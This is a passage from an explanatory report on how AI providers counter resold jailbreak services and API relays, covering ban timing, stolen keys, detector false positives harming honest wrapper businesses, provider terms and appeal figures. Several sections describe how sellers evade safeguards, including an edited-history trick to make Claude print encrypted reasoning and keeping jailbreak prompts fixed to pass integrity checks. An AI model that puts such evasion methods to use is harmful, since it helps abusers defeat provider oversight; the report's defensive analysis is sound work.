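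The second sign helps this much only if it is independent of the first. For example, people who care about privacy often use both a disposable email address and a privacy service's network address, so far more than ten innocent accounts could have both signs. Before a mass ban, the provider should check a sample of the group by hand, including accounts that barely fit it.

### Banning now or watching first

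An immediate ban stops the harm from the accounts the provider has found, but it also warns the operator. If the provider watches for a while first, it may find the rest of the pool and learn what the service sells.

To counter the copying of its models, Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to a particular organisation instead of banning them one by one, so that it can act against the whole operation. It learned a lot from MiniMax's campaign, which it detected while MiniMax was still training the model the campaign was meant to improve. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say whether it deliberately left the accounts open, or for how long.

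While a provider watches a jailbreak service, customers keep receiving harmful answers. Suppose the service obtains 2,000 a day. The provider could immediately ban the accounts it knows about, which the seller might need two days to replace. Or it could watch for a week and then ban the whole pool of accounts, which might keep the service offline for ten days.

The week of watching allows 14,000 harmful answers. An immediate ban would still have allowed 10,000, because the service would have been back for the last five days of that week. Watching therefore adds 4,000 harmful answers in the first week, but the later ban prevents 20,000, so waiting looks like the better choice.

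The comparison changes if the provider can recognise the seller's new accounts quickly. If it finds and bans them after one day each time, the service is online one day in every three, so it is offline 67% of the time. Repeating the slower method, with seven days of watching and ten days offline, keeps the service down 59% of the time. If the provider needs four days to find the new accounts, repeated quick bans keep it down 33% of the time. These numbers are invented, but a reliable prompt fingerprint seems to strengthen the case for banning at once because it makes each new account easy to find.

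A provider should not rely on averages when one answer could do enormous damage. If it finds a service helping people make biological weapons, it should not wait a week to learn more about the service's accounts. For less dangerous services, it could leave the accounts open and refuse only the worst requests, although a sudden rise in refusals might alert the seller.

The provider can also keep learning about an operation after a ban. Anthropic says it understood the life-sciences platform's operation better from the activity it saw after the platform returned. In a separate case involving Russian military procurement, Anthropic banned the account and then added monitoring for attempts to open new ones.

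### Warnings and lawsuits

Some pools contain accounts at several companies, so a provider that closes the accounts on its own platform may just push the traffic elsewhere. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Companies that had seen the same operators on their own platforms also helped Anthropic confirm who was behind some of the copying campaigns.

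The most useful thing for providers to share about a resold jailbreak is probably the prompt or its fingerprint. Sharing a fingerprint avoids circulating a working jailbreak, but fingerprints only match if the companies prepare and hash the text in the same way. A provider should have stronger evidence to warn other companies than to ban a customer itself, because a mistaken warning could make an honest business lose access to several models at once, and winning an appeal at one company might not change the decision at another.

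A lawsuit is even slower. Microsoft sued over Storm-2139 almost five months after it discovered the stolen keys. But a court can order the seizure of a seller's website, which a provider can't take down by closing accounts.

### The limit on changing earlier parts of a conversation

Providers can also change the product so that some kinds of abuse no longer work. Anthropic restricts edits to the system prompt, for example, though it does this to stop competitors from copying Claude's reasoning, not to stop jailbreak sellers.

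When Claude reasons before it answers, the API returns the reasoning encrypted, and the developer's software sends it back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation. The API now checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages have not changed since Claude produced the reasoning. If they have, the developer gets an error or can choose to have Claude continue without that reasoning.

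Anthropic first applied the limit to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because it saw the most abuse of this kind in new accounts. The limit applies to those accounts on Claude Fable 5.1 and on the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, and to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

A jailbreak prompt that never changes passes the check, because the check requires the same system prompt with each message. The seller can also use a different prompt in each new conversation, since a new conversation has no earlier reasoning to compare. If the seller changes the prompt during a conversation, that conversation would produce errors or continue without Claude's earlier reasoning. The same would happen to an honest game that updates a character's description in the system prompt after each turn.

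A related restriction causes more trouble for account pools. On several recent models, Claude can use earlier reasoning only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. Anthropic's developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, says that the API silently drops reasoning from any other account. The API can also drop reasoning from an account that is no longer in good standing. When a relay moves a conversation between unlinked accounts, the model therefore loses its earlier reasoning, and its next answer may take longer and use more tokens.

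The API has to detect that the reasoning came from another account in order to drop it, and Anthropic could in principle use this to link accounts. If hundreds of conversations moved between accounts registered to different people, those accounts would very probably share an operator. A few such moves would be much weaker evidence, since someone might have switched from a personal account to a work one. Anthropic describes the restriction as a way to protect private reasoning and make copying harder, and doesn't mention using it to find relays.

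### When the key is stolen

If the reseller is using a stolen key, the provider should notify the account holder and replace the key. Cancelling the old key stops the reseller immediately, but it also stops the account holder's product until someone installs the new key. If the provider sends a warning and waits, both the product and the jailbreak service keep running. Blocking the jailbreak prompt in that account could limit the harm in the meantime, because the account holder's requests don't contain it.

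An identity check is little help here. The owner would pass it, and the thief could go on using the key.

Suspending everything the owner runs does much more damage. Kragekjaer (2026), the developer of an app for dog owners, wrote on a Google Cloud forum that Google had suspended the app's project on April 5 over misused keys. The post said that by April 23 Google had not replied to an appeal and users could not sign in. This is one developer's account, and the repairs it lists include removing exposed keys from the app's code. But even if the developer was careless, the app's users had done nothing wrong.

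Anthropic's terms make account holders responsible for all activity under their accounts and require them to report unauthorised access immediately. A victim therefore can't assume the company will cancel the bill.

Providers could make stolen keys less useful by issuing credentials that expire. The extortionists in Anthropic's September 2026 report used one stolen key for about three weeks. A credential that lasted an hour would have stopped working the same day. Okta, which sells such a system, recommends that no credential last indefinitely. But the owner's software needs a secret to obtain each new credential, and a thief who steals that secret can obtain them too. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI tells customers to set up a list of permitted network addresses before they send requests. A copied key should then be useless to a thief who can't send requests through the owner's network.

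A reseller with other keys in its pool can keep serving customers after losing one. Still, one seller told Okta that hacked accounts are more likely to be shut down than accounts fraudulently created for sale. The seller had a history of cheating customers and was promoting the fraudulently created accounts, but the claim is plausible because the owner of a hacked account has good reason to complain about the charges.

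## The cost to legitimate wrapper businesses

A large jailbreak reseller loses one of its many accounts to a ban, but a small honest company often has only one account, so a mistaken ban stops its product for all its users. Providers can't prevent this mistake by looking at traffic alone, because many honest products, such as a garden shop's customer-service bot, also send the same prompt for all their users. A tutoring app uses its prompt to make the model give hints instead of answers, and a companion app uses its prompt to describe a character who must never step out of role.

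### Routers that operate openly

Model routers are the legitimate businesses that look most like relays. OpenRouter gives developers one connection to many companies' models and takes payment in prepaid credits. Developers can build that connection into their own products, so an end user's question may pass through an app and then OpenRouter before it reaches the provider. OpenRouter's customers write the system prompts, and some could be sending jailbreaks without OpenRouter's knowledge.

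Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), customers must follow each model provider's rules and make their own customers follow them too. OpenRouter's customers may not use a VPN to reach a model that its provider doesn't offer in their country. OpenRouter also tries to tell the provider which country each request came from, and it may cut off a customer if the provider asks. The relays in Beijing, by contrast, help customers get around such location rules.

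*Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the relay market, distinguishes legitimate routers, as Qian does, by their contracts with the providers. A provider can look up those contracts in its own files. According to the post, OpenRouter adds nothing to the providers' prices but charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit by card.

### What the providers' terms allow

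Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let account holders build products for end users but restrict the resale of access. The table draws on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's services agreement and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026).

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for end users | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but not if under-18s are likely to use them |
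| Resale of access | Only with Anthropic's express approval | No reselling or leasing of accounts, and no trade in API keys | No sublicensing of the API to third parties |
| Responsibility for end users | The account holder answers for all activity under its account | The same, including activity by people who use its app | The account holder answers for its use of the answers and for use by anyone it shares them with |
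| Getting around safeguards | No jailbreaking without Anthropic's permission | No bypassing of safety measures | No bypassing of safety features; looser settings may need Google's approval |

These documents date from different years. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates Anthropic's commercial terms to June 2025 and found them unchanged in October 2026. The OpenAI column uses the May 2025 version of its agreement, but ConductAtlas dates the current version to January 1, 2026. OpenAI (2026) kept the same ban on reselling accounts in a version for US government buyers. Google's rule on sublicensing comes from the general API terms in force five years ago (Google, 2021). The Gemini terms still incorporate those general terms, which Google may have reworded since.

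In these documents, none of the three companies defines how much a product must add before it stops being resale. The garden shop is an easy case because it sells plants, and its chatbot only helps customers choose them. A chat app that adds a logo and a two-line prompt is harder to classify because its customers pay mostly for the model. Anthropic's usage policy gives some guidance by forbidding companies from routing requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresenting which product is sending them.

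An earlier version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred developers from using Gemini to power another API, which is what a router does. The March 2026 version no longer contains that clause, but the rule against sublicensing may still require a router's operator to get Google's agreement.

An honest wrapper business can break a provider's rules without selling a jailbreak. For example, a homework app for 14-year-olds violates Google's terms, while Anthropic allows products for minors if their developers follow extra guidelines. A provider that finds a violation still has to determine whether the business is an honest wrapper or a jailbreak seller.

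### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

Suppose a provider has 100,000 wrapper accounts, 500 of which are abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. The detector then flags 450 abusive accounts and 995 legitimate ones, so only 31% of its flags are correct. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags about 100 legitimate accounts, and 82% of its flags are correct.

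The result also depends on how common abuse is, which providers don't publish. The table keeps the same detector and changes the number of abusive accounts:

| Abusive accounts in 100,000 | Correct flags if 1% of honest accounts trigger the detector | Correct flags if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 31% |
| 500 | 31% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 83% | 98% |

With 500 abusive accounts and a 1% false-positive rate, automatic bans would close more than two honest businesses for every abusive one. If each honest business served 1,000 people, nearly a million people would lose a service because of mistaken bans.

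A 0.1% false alarm rate is much better, but it is hard to verify. At that rate, a test on 1,000 accounts known to be honest would produce only one false alarm on average. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, the provider would have to test about 3,000 honest accounts without a single false alarm. Those accounts would also have to resemble the whole range of real products, including unusual ones.

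Repeated checks produce more mistakes. A weekly detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag 41% of honest accounts at least once in a year if its errors were independent. In practice, the errors would probably fall on the same accounts repeatedly, so fewer firms would be affected, but a chemistry tutoring business might have to defend itself every month.

Human review makes a detector like this usable. At half an hour each, the 1,445 flagged accounts would take one reviewer about 720 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work, while all 100,000 accounts would take 50,000 hours. If the reviewer correctly judged 95% of the honest flagged accounts and 95% of the abusive ones, the provider would ban about 428 abusive accounts and 50 honest ones, so about 90% of its bans would be right. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's, but a strange-looking prompt could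 easily cause both to be wrong.

Automatic action makes more sense where abuse is common. If 10% of new accounts running on free credit were abusive, about 91% of the flags from the detector with a 1% false-positive rate would be correct. New free-credit accounts probably also have fewer end users than established ones, so each mistake would hurt fewer people.

### Confidential prompts and private conversations

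End users have the least say when a provider bans an app's owner. xAI, for instance, states that allowing a customer to offer its models to end users creates no direct contract with them. A pupil whose tutoring app stops working can complain to the app's owner but has no ban of their own to appeal.

A wrapper's owner may have spent months on a system prompt and not want anyone else to read it. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a customer's prompts are confidential. Anthropic may use them only to exercise its rights and carry out its duties under the agreement, and may share them only with employees, agents and advisers who need them. That seems to let its staff check a prompt for violations. It is less clear whether Anthropic could send the prompt to another AI company as a warning, because the confidentiality clauses have no explicit exception for abuse.

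OpenAI's agreement is more permissive. After suspending or terminating a customer, OpenAI may share information about abusive content when reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. A prompt fingerprint would reveal much less than the text, though a lawyer might still question whether the contract covers sharing it.

How Google protects a customer's prompts depends on whether the customer pays. On the paid Gemini API, Google logs prompts for a limited time to detect violations and meet legal requirements. On the unpaid API, human reviewers may also read prompts to improve Google's products, after Google has disconnected the prompts from the customer's account. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get the paid protections even if they don't pay. Elsewhere, a start-up that considers its prompt a trade secret has a good reason to use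 the paid API.

Reviewing conversations also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. If reviewers read 20 conversations from each of the 995 wrongly flagged accounts, they would read 19,900 conversations from honest services. Some might come from a therapy app or a legal help line. The provider can reduce the intrusion by reading the shared system prompt first and opening conversations only if it is still unclear whether the service is legitimate.

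### Adult fiction, security research and victims

Some legitimate businesses want answers that a provider forbids. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content, including erotic chats, and makes no exception for fiction or for products that check their users' ages. An erotic companion app may therefore break Anthropic's rules even if it is legal and honest, and another provider might allow it. Banning the app would not be a false positive under Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic would be wrong to describe its owner to other companies as a jailbreak reseller.

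Anthropic makes an exception for security testing when the system's owner has agreed to it. Under its usage policy, a blocked answer does not by itself mean the customer broke the rules. This matters when a provider counts blocks by account, because an honest security firm could have one of the highest totals.

Giving honest firms more leeway can mean more harm to the people abusive services target. A scam victim usually doesn't know which AI account the scammer used, and so can't ask the provider to act quickly. If the 450 abusive accounts in the example each obtained ten harmful answers a day, a one-week wait for review would allow 31,500 harmful answers.

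A provider has little reason to wait when a file matches known child sexual abuse material, because someone has already confirmed that the file is illegal, leaving little to judge. In the first half of 2026, these matches produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. A match with a known jailbreak prompt is less conclusive.

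### The case for and against identifying resellers

Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares two versions of Anthropic's help page, both of which open with its case for identity checks: "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." Anthropic already requires business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use its services. Okta, which sells login systems, also favours stronger checks at sign-up.

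Strict identity checks would make it harder for a banned reseller to return under another name. They could also protect honest firms, because a provider that knows who runs an account can interpret its prompt in context and contact the owner before closing the account.

Few named organisations have publicly opposed identifying AI resellers in particular. The No AI Lockout campaign wants people who appeal account bans to get "a real review, a real reason, and a way back". A provider could meet that demand and still check everyone's identity.

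There are still serious objections to identity checks. Some honest developers don't have the right documents or a registered company, and a database of passports and selfies is an attractive target for thieves. The rules for handling the data can also differ by account type. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*, the July 2026 changes to Anthropic's privacy policy cover its consumer plans, while separate terms cover its developer platform.

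Determined resellers may get past identity checks anyway. *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* describes wholesalers who obtain identity documents through scams in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and sell relay operators replacement accounts for $7 to $20 each. The post doesn't give a source for these prices. If they are roughly right, an identity check adds very little to the cost of a new account, and the person whose documents the wholesaler used may be banned.

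Providers have a much stronger case for identifying the company that resells access than for identifying the people who use its product. Collecting the names of everyone who uses a therapy app would be far more intrusive, and an end-user identifier already lets the provider block one person without learning who they are.

### What ban and appeal figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The first two rows of the table come from two earlier updates (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2025).

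| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | About 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain either increase. It may have faced a wave of bulk registrations, or started banning accounts on weaker evidence. It may also have become more willing to admit mistakes, which would make the higher success rate good news.

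The number of reversals is a poor measure of how many bans were wrong. Only about 3.5% of the bans in the first half of 2026 led to an appeal. Some honest people don't know that they can appeal, or switch to another company's model instead. Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal, or restore an account that broke the rules once its owner has fixed the problem.

Rough estimates of how many bans were wrong vary widely with the assumptions. If all 42,000 reversals corrected mistakes and those were the only mistakes, 0.37% of the bans were wrong. If mistakes were as common among people who didn't appeal as among those who did, and reviewers judged every appeal correctly, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. The second figure is probably much too high, because someone who has lost a real account has more reason to appeal than a fraudster with many disposable ones.

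Anthropic could get a better estimate by having experienced staff recheck a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If they found ten mistakes in 1,000 cases, the error rate would be about 1%, give or take 0.6 percentage points.

Even a good overall estimate would reveal little about wrappers. Anthropic's figures don't separate developers from chat users, and an unused free account counts the same as a wrapper with 10,000 users. To show how much enforcement harms legitimate businesses, a provider would have to publish separate figures for API accounts and estimate how many end users lost service.

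### Reported suspensions

No well-documented public case shows a provider closing a wrapper business because it mistook the firm's system prompt for a jailbreak. In the closest reported cases, the cause was different or too few details are available to judge. *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* reports that Anthropic temporarily suspended the personal account of OpenClaw's founder in April 2026, but that dispute was about powering the agent with flat-rate subscriptions, which Anthropic stopped allowing around the same time.

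*Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for developers, cites recent reports of a company losing access to Claude across its whole organisation. It warns that access, appeals and billing may get out of sync, so a firm could be paying for a service it can't use. The suspended app for dog owners shows how badly a suspension can affect end users, but its developer blamed misused keys rather than a suspicious prompt.

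The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that wrongful bans are rare. A small company may not want to tell its customers that a provider accused it of abuse, and may not know what triggered the ban. Companies can also present a deserved ban as a mistake. Outsiders can rarely tell the difference, because neither side publishes the prompts.

### Safeguards for honest firms

A firm that loses access by mistake can expect little compensation. Anthropic's commercial terms rule out liability for any losses from a suspension, including lost profits and lost data. They also require the two sides to try to settle a dispute informally for up to 45 days before either can go to arbitration. OpenAI's agreement sets this period at 60 days. A tutoring app that goes offline just before exams could lose most of its customers long before then, so preventing mistakes and correcting them quickly matter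 more than the right to sue.

Warnings are one way to prevent harm to legitimate wrapper businesses. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic added warnings and limits to the list of measures in the usage policy that took effect on November 12, 2026. A warning lets an honest firm find the user who caused the trouble, but it also gives a reseller time to move its customers. Warnings therefore suit an established account with a payment history better than a new account that is already sending a known jailbreak.

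Blocking only the suspected prompt keeps the firm's other products running while the provider investigates. Similarly, under OpenAI's agreement, the company may ask a customer to suspend an offending end user's account before doing so itself. But the agreement distinguishes people who have such accounts from people who use a customer's app, so this clause may not cover a wrapper's users. OpenAI also promises reasonable efforts to keep a suspension narrow, but only in what it calls a security emergency.

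Firms also need to know why they lost access. Before Anthropic can terminate an agreement for a serious breach, it must describe the breach and allow 30 days to fix it. But it can suspend access immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer or an end user has broken the rules, and it promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice. A useful notice would include the product, the dates and the kind of violation, such as requests for malware under the tutoring prompt on May 3. These details would let an honest firm search its own records without revealing much to a reseller about how the detector works.

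Registered reseller status would give routers and similar businesses a clearer position. Anthropic already has authorised resellers. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* for US federal agencies, for example, name Carahsoft Technology Corporation as the company that sells them access. Registration could give a provider a named contact and an agreed way to handle complaints. It should not exempt a reseller from checks, because a registered router can still pass on a customer's jailbreak.

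Buying through a reseller also makes customers depend on it. Under the federal terms, Anthropic may cut off an agency if the reseller, Carahsoft, fails to pay for that agency's use, and Anthropic then has no duty to serve the agency directly. A small developer who buys through a registered router would need to ask what happens if the router gets into trouble.

The most valuable safeguard is probably a fast appeal, decided by someone who didn't approve the ban. A provider with limited staff could first review appeals from the accounts that serve the most people, since reversing a mistaken ban restores service to all of them. A target, such as a decision within two working days, would also let outsiders check whether the process works.

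Routers complicate appeals. If OpenRouter suspends a customer over a model provider's rules, its terms leave the customer to resolve the matter with that provider. But the customer may have no account there, and the provider may see only a hashed identifier for them. Unless OpenRouter and the provider share a case number that the customer can quote, the provider may be unable to find the decision under appeal.
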